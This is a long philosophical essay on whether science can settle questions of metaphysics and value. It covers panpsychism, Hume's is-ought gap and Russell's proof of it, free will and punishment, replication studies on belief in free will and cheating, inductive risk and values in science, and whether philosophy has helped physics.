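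- A materialist would say that the brain activity constitutes the pain.
- A dualist would say that the brain activity causes the pain, according to special laws that connect brains and minds.
- A panpsychist would say that the pain is what the brain activity is like in itself. Physicists describe what matter does, and consciousness is what it is.

Goff's qualification about "some forms" matters because brain science does count against some kinds of dualism. A dualist might believe that the mind affects neurons in ways that physical forces cannot explain. Neuroscientists could look for such effects, much as physicists look for the radiation that collapse theories predict, and nobody has found these effects in the brain. But brain science cannot count against a view designed to fit every correlation neuroscientists might find.

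The physicist Sean Carroll accepts that panpsychists can leave the equations of physics unchanged, but he thinks this is the flaw in their view. In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* (2021), he uses a famous argument against physicalism to defend it. Philosophers imagine a zombie that is physically identical to a person but has no consciousness. If the known laws of physics are complete, the zombie moves exactly as the person does, and even says "I am conscious" for the same physical reasons. So if consciousness is added to physics without changing the equations, it does not help explain why people say they are conscious. Carroll thinks physicalism is better because it does not add something that explains so little.

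This is a good argument, the same one physicists had against the ether, but it works only if the thing we could drop makes no difference. A panpsychist can reply that consciousness is what the particles are, not something added to them, so without it there would be nothing for the equations to describe. Carroll can say that physicists have never needed to know what particles are in themselves. Goff thinks we do need to know, because each of us is directly aware of our own experience, which the equations leave out. Veit's complaint that panpsychists want to abandon physics does not apply to this version of panpsychism, because its defenders and Carroll would expect the same reading from every instrument in a neuroscience laboratory.

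## Can science answer questions of value?

Carroll and the panpsychists disagree about what exists even though they would expect the same reading from every instrument. Similarly, two judges might accept everything that neuroscientists and criminologists tell them about a murderer, yet one might think he deserves to suffer while the other thinks nobody ever does. According to the value claim, such questions belong to philosophy because scientific findings can't settle them.

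The best-known reason for believing that science cannot answer questions of value comes from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he remarked that writers on morality start by saying what is the case, then suddenly shift to what ought to be. He thought they owed their readers an explanation, because it "seems altogether inconceivable" that one could deduce the second kind of statement from the first.

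The is–ought gap, or Hume's law, is the claim that no normative conclusion follows from purely factual premises. A blog post, *Russell on Barriers to Entailment* (2021), says that people use the name "Hume's law" for several different principles, none of which is what Hume meant. But the claim is worth testing regardless of who first made it.

In simple cases, it seems obvious that we can't deduce normative conclusions from factual premises. We can't deduce that no one should be punished just from the claim that the brain starts every action before the person is aware of deciding to act, since someone could accept that claim and still want murderers to go to prison. In 1960, however, the logician Arthur Prior found a way to deduce normative conclusions from factual premises using only elementary logic.

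### Prior's dilemma

Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of that name, explains Prior's argument with an example about tea-drinking and the shooting of New Zealanders. It works just as well with free will. Here is one argument:

- The brain acts first.
- So either the brain acts first or no one should be punished.

And here is another:

- The brain does not act first.
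- Either the brain acts first or no one should be punished.
- So no one should be punished.

Both arguments are valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If the "either–or" sentence is normative, the argument with one premise goes from a fact to a normative conclusion. If it isn't, the argument with two premises does, because neither premise is normative but its conclusion, "no one should be punished", certainly is. In either case, the supposed gap between facts and norms seems to fail.

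Neither argument would help a judge. Someone who accepts the "either-or" sentence only because the brain acts first has learned nothing about punishment. She could replace "no one should be punished" with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" and the argument would still be valid. Someone who thinks the brain does not act first has no reason to accept the "either-or" sentence unless she already believes no one should be punished.

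In 1989 Pigden turned the point about hedgehogs into a proof. He argued that a valid argument can introduce a new moral word in its conclusion only if we could replace that word with any other of the same grammatical type and the argument would still be valid. But his proof doesn't apply to logical words like "not" and "all", so he has to deny that "ought" is one of them, although many logicians study it as one.

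### How Gillian Russell repairs the gap

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell avoids this problem by defining normative sentences by how they behave, not by the words in them. Each of her models contains a set of possible worlds. One is the actual world, and at least one is "superb", meaning roughly that everything in it is as it ought to be. "No one should be punished" is true in a model if no one is punished in any of its superb worlds.

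A sentence is normative if we can make it go from true to false by changing which worlds count as superb while keeping all the facts the same. "No one should be punished" is normative because it would be false if we counted worlds in which murderers go to prison as superb. "The brain acts first" is not normative because changing our standards doesn't change what brains do.

Russell then proves that a normative conclusion does not follow from a non-normative set of premises, unless the truth of the premises guarantees that the conclusion will stay true however we change the standards.

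If the exception does not apply, there is a model in which the premises are true and some change of standards makes the conclusion false. Because the premises are not normative, they stay true after the change. The resulting model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

The theorem deals with both of Prior's arguments. The "either–or" sentence is normative on Russell's definition because its truth depends on our standards if the brain does not act first. But if the premise of the one-premise argument is true, the brain does act first, and the sentence is true whatever our standards are. So this argument falls under the exception. The two premises of the other argument, taken together, are normative because they can both be true only if no one should be punished, and a change of standards could make that false. So this argument gets its normative conclusion from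 normative premises.

An earlier version, in Greg Restall and Russell's *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), used a stricter test that counted the "either–or" sentence as neither normative nor factual. Peter Vranas objected that the theorem then did not settle whether such sentences could follow from facts.

The exception also covers an argument that matters more to the free will debate. Many philosophers think that "ought" implies "can". If they are right and Ted could not have left the last beer for his friend, it isn't true that he ought to have. George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that this kind of inference seems to go from a fact to a normative conclusion. Russell accepts that the inference is valid. If Ted leaves the beer in no possible world, he leaves it in no superb world, whichever worlds we count as superb.

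This makes the gap narrower than people often suppose, since a fact about what people can do could cancel an obligation. But an incompatibilist who wants to use the inference in a deterministic world faces a problem. She thinks Ted could not have left the beer, because only one future was possible. If we count only that future as possible, there is only one possible world. At least one world must be superb, so it has to be this one, and everything that happens in it ought to happen, including the murders. To avoid that conclusion, she needs a different logic of "ought" or a different sense of "can".

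Russell proves similar theorems about other subjects. For example, we can't normally deduce a claim about the future from claims about the past. As Pigden says, nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about the future, so the is–ought gap doesn't show that there are no facts about right and wrong.

The theorem also doesn't show that scientists can't discover such facts. Astronomers predict eclipses from past observations, even though no eclipse follows logically from them, and perhaps we could also learn about values from evidence that falls short of proof. But astronomers can wait and see whether an eclipse happens, and it is much less clear what would count as checking a claim about what a murderer deserves.

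### Harris on well-being

Sam Harris, a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience, argues in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that science can determine human values. He asks us to imagine a universe in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can, which he calls "the worst possible misery for everyone". He thinks that if "bad" means anything, it applies to this universe, and anything else would be better. How creatures could escape such misery depends on how their minds and the world work, and scientists can study both. Harris concludes that there must be right and wrong answers about how to move towards greater well-being, even if we never find them all.

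Critics usually reply that Harris has assumed that well-being is what matters. Neuroscientists might one day measure how much people suffer in prison, but they could not show by measurement that suffering is the only thing that counts against a prison. Agreeing that universal misery is bad doesn't do much to support his assumption, because nearly every moral theory implies that it is bad. People disagree about cases in which one person gains and another loses, or in which someone might deserve to lose.

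Harris answers that every science starts from assumptions it cannot prove. Doctors assume that health is worth having. They can't prove this to someone who would rather be constantly sick, and the word "health" is hard to define, but nobody concludes that medicine is unscientific. Physicists assume that we should respect evidence and logic. Harris thinks it is unfair to demand a deeper foundation for a science of morality than for physics or medicine.

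This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ethics can't be objective because it has to start from an assumption, but it is weaker as an argument that science determines values. A doctor can tell a patient that chemotherapy will probably give her six more months and make her feel ill for most of them. Whether those months are worth it is not a medical question, although the doctor's figures matter a great deal to the answer. Ryan Born, who won an essay contest that Harris held for his critics, argued that Harris had chosen well-being as the basic value by philosophical argument before any science began.

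Harris also uses "science" broadly, to include all careful reasoning about the world. In that sense, a philosopher who argues well about punishment is doing science. This makes the claim that science leaves questions of value to philosophy false by definition, much as Russell's rule made it true by definition that only science has answers. If "science" instead means observation and experiment, Harris's starting point is not a scientific result.

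Punishment shows why the starting point matters. In 1797 Kant imagined an island people deciding to disband their society and scatter throughout the world. He held that they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison, so that he got what his actions deserved. Suppose the murderer is no longer dangerous, nobody will ever hear what happened to him, and killing him would comfort no one. Harris would have to say the execution is wrong, since it only reduces well-being. Kant could agree about its effect on everyone's well-being and still think justice requires it. Harris's view may well be more humane, but he can't defend it against Kant by measuring anything.

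### From "no ultimate source" to "no retribution"

Many people who deny free will, including Harris and Sapolsky, also reject retribution, which is making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. No one is the ultimate source of their acts. (Partly empirical)
2. People deserve to suffer for a wrong only if they are its ultimate source. (Normative)
3. So no one deserves to suffer for a wrong. (Follows from 1 and 2)
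4. Making people suffer as retribution is justified only if they deserve it. (Normative)
5. So retribution is never justified. (Follows from 3 and 4)

Few people would dispute the fourth step, since retribution is supposed to give people what they deserve. The second step is the controversial one. Sapolsky's evidence about genes, hormones and childhood supports the first step, but a compatibilist can accept all of it and still say that a murderer deserves to suffer because he understood what he was doing and did it anyway.

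The philosopher Derk Pereboom defends the second step with four imaginary cases. In each, Professor Plum kills someone for selfish reasons and meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. In the first case, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life. In the third, a strict upbringing made him selfish, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum is not to blame when the neuroscientists control him, and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him blameworthy.

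Some compatibilists say that moment-to-moment control leaves Plum with no agency of his own. Others start from the ordinary case, where they are confident that Plum is to blame, and reason backwards to the other cases. Both sides rely on moral judgements about the cases, and a brain scan of Plum would not help them.

A more cautious argument against retribution doesn't require us to know that free will is an illusion. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt before they punish anyone, because it is so bad to harm people who don't deserve it. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone deserves to suffer, so perhaps we should not make people suffer on the assumption that they do. But this argument also has a normative premise, about how sure we must be before we harm someone.

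### Punishment without desert

In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Pereboom argues that even if nobody deserves to suffer, we may still detain dangerous criminals to protect everyone else. He compares them to people who carry a deadly infectious disease, whom we may quarantine even though they aren't to blame for being infected.

The comparison with quarantine also limits what we may do. We shouldn't quarantine someone with a cold or treat carriers worse than safety requires. Pereboom concludes that the state should detain only seriously dangerous people, make their lives as decent as it can, and try to rehabilitate them.

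Saul Smilansky objects that treating criminals like quarantined disease carriers would be far too expensive. He argues that if prisoners don't deserve any hardship, we owe them compensation for losing their freedom, so prisons should be more like good hotels. Such prisons would deter fewer people from crime, so we would need more of them. Defenders of quarantine can answer that we don't owe carriers luxury, and that losing one's freedom is unpleasant enough to deter most people. Empirical studies could show how well comfortable prisons deter crime, but not how much we owe the people in them.

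Another worry is that people can be quarantined without having done anything wrong. If a test could identify people who were very likely to kill, the comparison seems to allow us to detain them in advance. A retributivist can easily rule this out, because people who haven't committed a crime don't deserve punishment. Pereboom can reply that such tests are unreliable and that freedom matters a great deal, but a reliable test would leave him with a harder choice.

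### Strawson's defence of blame

P. F. Strawson thought both sides had misunderstood blame. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he pointed out that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent it only if he did it out of contempt. Resentment is a response to ill will, as gratitude is to good will, and Strawson thought such feelings were part of having relationships with other people.

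We sometimes set resentment aside when we learn that the man slipped, or that he is a small child or seriously ill. In the last two cases we may take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see him as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Determinism doesn't imply that everyone slips, is a child or is ill, so Strawson saw no reason why it should make us excuse everybody.

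He also doubted that we could take the objective attitude to everyone all the time. Even if we could, he thought it would be rational to decide whether to do so by considering "the gains and losses to human life", not by finding out whether determinism is true.

Pereboom replies that we could give up resentment without treating people as objects. If a friend betrays you, you can be hurt and disappointed, tell her she has wronged you, and ask her to change, all without thinking she deserves to suffer. He believes relationships would survive, and many would improve, because anger so often makes things worse.

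Strawson's argument is more convincing about relationships than about prisons. It may be impossible to love someone you could never resent, but it doesn't follow that the state should make a stranger suffer. The fact that people can't help feeling resentment also doesn't show that it is fair. But Strawson and Pereboom disagree partly about what would happen if people gave up the idea of desert, and psychologists can study that.

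### What happens when people doubt free will?

Loeb feared that losing the belief in free will would greatly harm society. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published two experiments that seemed to support him. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues describe them in detail in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020).

In the first experiment, 30 people read a passage by Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Some read an attack on free will, and others read a passage about consciousness that did not mention free will. They then did 20 sums on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. People who had read the attack on free will let the answer appear more often.

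That experiment counted people as cheating if they did nothing. In the second, with 122 people, cheating took some effort. Participants spent a minute on each of 15 statements, and some groups read statements that supported determinism. They then answered 15 difficult test questions for a dollar each, and some groups could pay themselves without anyone checking. Those who had read the determinist statements and could cheat took the most money. A group that read the same statements but could not cheat earned less, so the statements had not just made people better at the test.

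Other laboratories struggled to get the same results. *Many Labs 5* tested whether an earlier replication had failed because its text was too hard to understand. The researchers gave some of their 621 participants a clearer text and a better questionnaire, but neither this version nor the earlier one changed people's belief in free will or made them cheat more. Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran five studies with about 2,500 people in total and describe their efforts as "largely unsuccessful".

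*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022), by Genschow, Cracco, Schooler and colleagues, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 means the averages of two groups differ by as much as individuals typically differ from their group's average.

| Study | Effect on belief in free will | Effect on cheating |
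|---|---|---|
| Vohs and Schooler, first experiment | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| Vohs and Schooler, second experiment | 1.46 | 0.84 |
| *Many Labs 5* | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Genschow and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.39 (not significant); 0.00 after correction |

The correction is needed because a small experiment gives a statistically significant result only if it finds a large effect, and researchers are more likely to publish significant results. In these experiments, the smaller studies did tend to find larger effects. Once Genschow and colleagues allowed for this, the effects on cheating, other antisocial behaviour and punishment disappeared. Only eight experiments measured cheating, so the correction is uncertain. The researchers stress that they have not ruled out an effect. A text that barely changes people's beliefs may be too weak to affect their behaviour.

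The texts also made people less likely to believe that the mind is separate from the body, and slightly more likely to believe in fate. So even if people had behaved worse, doubt about free will might not have been the reason.

Some studies compare people who already hold different beliefs, so they don't depend on a text that may only weakly change what people believe. Crone and Levy (2018) did four such studies in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* People who cared more about being moral were generally more generous and cheated less, which suggests that the tests worked. But people who believed in free will did not behave better than others.

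### Less hatred, or only less punishment?

Recent research suggests that doubting free will might do good. In Rationale Magazine's *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (2026), a psychologist describes two experiments run with Brock Bastian. In one, 260 people wrote about a time when they had hurt someone. Those who then read arguments against free will forgave themselves more than those who read arguments for it. In the other, 262 people wrote about someone who had hurt them, and those who read the arguments against free will felt less hatred and were more forgiving. In both experiments, people still said the wrongdoer was responsible and at fault.

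This is close to what Pereboom would hope for. But the University of Melbourne's *Memory, learning, personality and beliefs*, which appears to summarise the experiment on self-forgiveness, gives a fairly small effect of 0.36. It also mentions no group that read a neutral text, so the arguments for free will may have made people harder on themselves, rather than the arguments against it making them gentler. The experiments also measured feelings soon after people read a text, whereas Strawson was concerned with what would happen if people gave up resentment permanently.

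The same article describes *Free Will Belief Predicts Individual and Societal Punitiveness Across 44 Countries*, a study that surveyed 8,917 people. It found that people with a stronger belief in free will were more punitive about everyday wrongs such as lying. Countries where the belief was stronger also had higher rates of imprisonment and more support for the death penalty.

A survey can't show that the belief causes the punitiveness. The two may also be connected by definition. The researchers asked how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and many philosophers define free will as the control people need to deserve punishment. Anyone who thinks of free will that way should give related answers about free will and punishment.

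Experiments could help separate cause from correlation. Omnicuris (2026), a medical education site, reports on four experiments by St Quinton and colleagues with 3,182 people. Arguments against free will had the strongest immediate effect when people read both a text and a list of statements, or wrote about their own lives. These people also became less punitive. In one experiment, however, the differences between methods had disappeared by the end of the session.

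There may also be downsides. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) writes in *People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive* that believers in free will tend to feel better in everyday life, and that encouraging the belief may make people feel even better. She is reporting on the study *Are Free Will Believers Happier?* (2026).

### Which moral conclusions could these findings change?

The findings matter most to people who judge a practice by its results. If doubting free will made people much more dishonest, scientists would have a reason to be careful about how they announce that free will is an illusion. The failed replications make this reason much weaker. If the doubt made people less hateful without making them less responsible, Strawson would have less reason to fear the loss of resentment. Vargas defends blame because it helps people respond to moral reasons, so he would have to reconsider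 if blame mostly made them ashamed.

Findings can also change whom we blame, if we already accept a suitable moral principle. Shepherd describes an experiment in which people heard a stranger apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went to help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought five others were listening. If people deserve less blame when their situation makes it harder to do the right thing, this result is a reason to be gentler with someone who stood by in a crowd. Someone who thinks blame depends only on whether the bystander could have helped will see no such reason.

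None of these experiments could show whether anyone deserves to suffer. Vohs and Schooler likewise accepted that their results had no bearing on whether free will exists. The fact that a belief makes people honest, or that giving it up makes them kinder, does not show whether it is true.

Even the question of what to tell the public about free will isn't wholly empirical. Suppose later experiments showed beyond doubt that people cheat twice as often once they stop believing in it. Smilansky thinks the belief is partly an illusion, but that society depends on it and we should be wary of destroying it. Others would say that people are entitled to the truth about themselves, even if some of them behave worse when they hear it. Psychologists could tell both sides how much more cheating to expect, but not how much they should accept for the sake of honesty.

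## Can science do its own work without philosophy or values?

Before psychologists can report how much people cheat, they have to decide whether they have enough evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that such decisions are partly ethical. If he was right, science can't be separated from values even while scientists are establishing their results, before anyone asks what to do with them.

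Rudner thought the usual arguments that science involves value judgments were weak. Scientists choose which problems to study, and somebody has to decide that science is worth doing, but one can reply that these choices come before the science starts. Scientists also have biases, but a good scientist tries to keep them out of her results.

Rudner's argument is about accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which is surely part of a scientist's job. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb test would not set off an uncontrollable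 chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a man with a brain tumour has attacked a stranger, and a neuroscientist has to decide whether to tell the court that he could not control what he did. She and the court agree on what "control" means. After examining him, she puts the probability that he could not control the attack at p.

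If she wrongly tells the court that he lacked control (a false acceptance), he may escape a sentence he should have received. If he did lack control and she declines to say so (a false rejection), the court may punish him for something he could not help.

If she accepts the hypothesis, the probability that she is wrong is 1 − p. If she rejects it, the probability is p. To find the expected cost of each choice, we multiply the probability of the mistake by its cost. Accepting has the lower expected cost when

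(1 − p) × C(false acceptance) < p × C(false rejection)

Adding p × C(false acceptance) to both sides and rearranging gives a rule for when to accept:

p > C(false acceptance) / [C(false acceptance) + C(false rejection)]

Suppose she thinks that wrongly excusing the man would be nine times as bad as wrongly holding him responsible. With weights of 9 and 1, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If she thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. So if p is 0.8, she should tell the court that he lacked control if she uses the 0.5 threshold but not if she uses 0.9, although the medical evidence is the same. A colleague who thinks wrongly holding him responsible would be nine times as bad as wrongly excusing him would use a threshold of 0.1.

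The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* applies the same reasoning to verdicts. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9. In a civil case, where mistakes in either direction may be equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. This simplified rule leaves out the benefits of correct verdicts, but including them would require more value judgments.

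Researchers rarely do this calculation. They often use a conventional threshold instead, such as the 5% significance level. At that level, a test will still give a positive result about one time in twenty when there is no real effect. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such figures. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects in an experiment of the same size. A researcher who follows the convention accepts that trade-off, even if she hasn't thought about it.

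### Could scientists just report probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that nobody could accept a hypothesis without a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept any of them, and let other people decide what to do.

Jeffrey imagined a laboratory that tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. Whether the evidence is strong enough to accept that the whole batch is safe depends on who will receive the vaccine. The evidence might be strong enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. If the laboratory gives a single verdict, it will be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for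 monkeys. If the laboratory reports a probability, the doctor and the vet can each decide based on how bad each possible mistake would be. Reporting a probability matters even more for a law of nature, because people may rely on it in countless different decisions.

Jeffrey's proposal seems right for the courtroom too. The neuroscientist could report a probability of 0.8 and leave the consequences of error to the judge, who has the authority to weigh them.

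Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that determining that a probability is 0.8 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.8. The neuroscientist still has to decide whether she has examined the man carefully enough to give that figure, and how careful she should be depends on what would happen if she got it wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either.

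Jeffrey has a point that you can be 80% confident that it will rain without first accepting a theory about your own confidence. But a witness has to stop testing at some point and say something. Jeffrey also admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how to work out such probabilities, and it does not look much like science as we know it, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

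In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. One of her reasons is that public decisions differ from private ones. A psychiatrist may privately have a precise degree of confidence, but if a form allows only "likely" or "very likely", she has to decide which way to round it, and the safer choice depends on what the reader will do with her answer.

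### Value judgements before there is a result

Jeffrey's proposal also assumes that scientists have settled what the data are before they calculate a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes a case in which they had not. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, a pollutant, for two years. They used 50 female rats at each dose and examined slices of their livers for tumours. Other pathologists examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations found different numbers of tumours. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed about some of the slides, so they voted and counted four out of seven as a consensus.

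A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will probably make dioxin look safer than it is, and regulators may then allow too much of it. If she calls every doubtful growth cancerous, they may impose needless costs on industry. Maine did relax its regulation after the 1990 evaluation. Any probability calculated from the tumour counts will depend on the pathologist's choice.

Researchers could avoid telling the pathologists which rats received dioxin. Douglas agrees that this often helps, but it couldn't fully work here. At the two higher doses, the livers also showed signs of poisoning that any pathologist would recognise, and most of the doubtful growths were in those livers. Using more rats would make both kinds of error less likely, but a study with only 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

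*Values in Science*, Douglas's later survey of the debate, distinguishes two roles that values can play. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when someone refuses to do an experiment because it would make monkeys suffer. In an indirect role, a value helps a scientist decide whether she has enough evidence. Douglas thinks that when scientists interpret evidence, ethical and social values should have only the indirect role, so a pathologist may not call a growth harmless because she would like it to be. One way to check whether a scientist is keeping values to that role is to see how she responds to better evidence. If she never changes her mind, either she cares about only one kind of mistake or she is believing what she wants to believe.

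Sometimes the indirect role is unnecessary too. Douglas gives the example of research on the coherence of atom beams, where it is hard to imagine a mistake harming anyone outside the field. There is also little point in weighing the consequences of a mistake that almost certainly hasn't happened.

She argues against the value-free ideal, which holds that ethical and social values may affect what scientists study and how they treat their subjects, but not what they infer from the evidence. Isaac Levi gave an early defence of it, arguing that scientists should all follow the same standards of inference and ignore the wider consequences of being wrong. Shared standards make results easier to compare. If every pathologist set her own standard according to how bad she thought each kind of error was, nobody could compare tumour counts from two laboratories without knowing the values of the people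 who made them. But somebody has to choose the shared standard, and pathologists will miss more cancers under some standards than under others.

Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023), in *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal*, object that the value-free ideal Douglas attacks is an ideal for seeking knowledge. If so, a pathologist's duty to protect the public might sometimes give her a good reason to depart from it, but this would not show that the ideal is wrong for someone who only wants the truth. The objection might save the ideal, though the pathologist would still need a value judgement to do her job.

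### When the value is in the hypothesis

"This growth is cancerous" is not itself a judgement that anything is good or bad, but some scientific hypotheses do depend on value judgements. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova called them mixed claims in a 2018 article on whether the science of well-being can be objective. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgement. For example, researchers can use surveys to test whether long commutes reduce well-being, but first they need a view about what it is for a life to go well. "Tiredness reduces free will" is also a mixed claim if free will is the control that people need to deserve blame.

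Suppose parents of small children have fewer pleasant moments in a day than other people but find their lives more meaningful. Whether small children reduce their parents' well-being then depends on how much pleasure and meaning each contribute to a good life, which we could not learn from more data about the parents' days.

A defender of the division thesis could split the claim in two, so that psychologists report that parents have fewer pleasant moments and philosophers decide whether pleasant moments are what matters. This works if the psychologists describe their results that narrowly. But a government deciding whether to pay for longer parental leave wants to know whether it will improve people's lives. And because the psychologists had to choose what to measure before they started, they may have no data on whatever the philosophers later decide is important.

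Alexandrova thinks that mixed claims can still be objective if researchers handle them properly. She worries that researchers may impose their own values on others, or fail to notice that they have made a value judgement. She says they should first make the value judgements in their measures explicit, then check whether the result depends on anything people disagree about. If long commutes make people worse off on every plausible view of well-being, the disagreement doesn't matter. If the result changes from one view to another, the researchers should consult the people it concerns, including those whose well-being they are measuring.

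Alexandrova's conditions for objectivity would make it harder for researchers to pass off their own preferences as findings, but they can't guarantee that the values people agree on are correct. Prisoners, guards and officials might all agree on a measure of well-being in prison that sets too low a standard.

### Does philosophy help physicists?

Someone could accept all this and still think that philosophers don't help us find out how the world works. The physicist Steven Weinberg was more careful than Hawking, who announced that philosophy was dead. Weinberg called a chapter of *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992) "Against Philosophy". According to *Physics Needs Philosophy. Philosophy Needs Physics* (Rovelli, 2018), Weinberg accepted that philosophy occasionally gives physicists a good idea, but thought that it does more harm than good and is often a straitjacket they have to free themselves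 from.

One of the best examples of harm comes from *Science and Philosophy* by de Haro (2013), a physicist who disagrees with Weinberg. René Descartes held that bodies can affect each other only by contact, so the Sun could not pull on a planet through empty space. He supposed instead that whirlpools of invisible matter carry the planets round, and he explained magnetism by particles shaped like screws. Since nobody could see the particles, he could adjust their shapes to suit almost any observation, but he could not predict anything precisely.

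Newton showed in his *Principia* (1687) that Descartes's whirlpools did not fit the motions of the planets. He calculated that if the spinning Sun drove a whirlpool, a planet's year would increase with the square of its distance from the Sun. Saturn is about nine and a half times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last about 90 of ours. It actually lasts about 29, as Kepler's laws require. Many of Descartes's followers still rejected Newton's theory because it did not explain gravity by contact. Their philosophical view about what could exist made them slower to accept a better theory.

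De Haro replies that examples like this show how much philosophy matters, because it could not have harmed physicists if it were useless to them. He also thinks that physicists cannot avoid having some philosophical view, so they had better have a good one. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls philosophy irrelevant. But Weinberg's complaint was that philosophy is mostly a hindrance, and showing that bad philosophy can harm physics doesn't show that philosophy usually helps it.

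De Haro therefore also needs examples of philosophy helping science, and his main one is quantum cryptography. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen considered two particles that have interacted and then moved far apart. By measuring one, a physicist can learn a property of the other without touching it. The three argued that the second particle must already have had that property, so quantum mechanics was incomplete. After the war most physicists lost interest in the question, and students who worried about what the theory meant learned to "shut up and calculate".

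In the 1970s a group of physicists in California, some of whom combined quantum mechanics with psychedelic drugs, took up these arguments and Bell's work on them. They hoped to send messages faster than light, and even to reach dead colleagues. One of them, Nick Herbert, designed a device for faster-than-light messages that would have worked if it could perfectly copy a photon. In 1982 other physicists found the flaw by proving that nothing can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The same theorem helps explain why a spy cannot secretly copy photons that carry a code. In 1991 Artur Ekert showed how two people could use Bell's inequality to check whether anyone had tampered with their photons. They should not trust the code if S falls too far below 2√2.

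So a dispute about whether quantum mechanics describes reality completely led to useful physics. But it was not the only route to quantum cryptography. Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard had already published a method in 1984 that used single photons and did not need Bell's inequality. Nearly everyone in de Haro's story was also a physicist. His example is good evidence that philosophical questions can help physicists, but weaker evidence that physicists need philosophers.

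Rovelli's examples have the same strengths and weaknesses. Einstein said that reading the philosophical works of Ernst Mach and Henri Poincaré helped him develop special relativity. By asking what anyone could observe, he came to doubt that two distant events are simply either simultaneous or not. Heisenberg also said that he wanted to base quantum mechanics only on quantities observable in principle. Rovelli calls both discoveries inconceivable without the philosophy of the time. This is too strong, since nobody knows what Einstein would have done if he had read other books. The suspicion of unobservable things that Einstein found useful in Mach also led Mach to doubt the existence of atoms.

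Rovelli even adds a new example of harm to Weinberg's case. He thinks many physicists have picked up a crude version of Karl Popper's philosophy, in which a theory is worth developing as long as no experiment has refuted it, and that they have wasted years on speculative theories as a result. For example, many of them expected the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva to find the new particles that supersymmetry predicts, but it did not. Rovelli proposes examining such assumptions, and he thinks philosophers are better trained than physicists to notice ambiguities and gaps in arguments. That seems sensible, but he gives no example of a philosopher who has corrected this mistake.

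### How often do scientists use philosophy of science?

A few stories can't show how often philosophy helps science. In *The visibility of philosophy of science in the sciences, 1980-2018*, Khelfaoui, Gingras and colleagues tried to measure how much attention scientists pay to philosophy of science. They used a large database to find out who had cited articles from 17 leading journals in the field.

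| Where the citations came from | Share |
|---|---|
| Philosophy of science | 30.2% |
| Other philosophy | 19.7% |
| Social sciences and other humanities | 28.8% |
| Natural sciences, medicine, engineering and mathematics | 21.3% |

Most of the scientific citations came from clinical medicine, biology and physics, and hardly any came from chemistry. Three of the 17 journals are about medicine, which may partly explain clinical medicine's large share.

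The table shows that about a fifth of the citations these journals receive come from scientists. This does not mean that a fifth of scientists' references are to philosophy, and scientists could still be ignoring philosophy almost all the time.

Citations are also a poor guide to influence, as Khelfaoui and colleagues acknowledge. Einstein's papers on relativity did not formally cite Mach or Hume, although he said that both had influenced him. And scientists sometimes cite a paper only to show that they know it exists.

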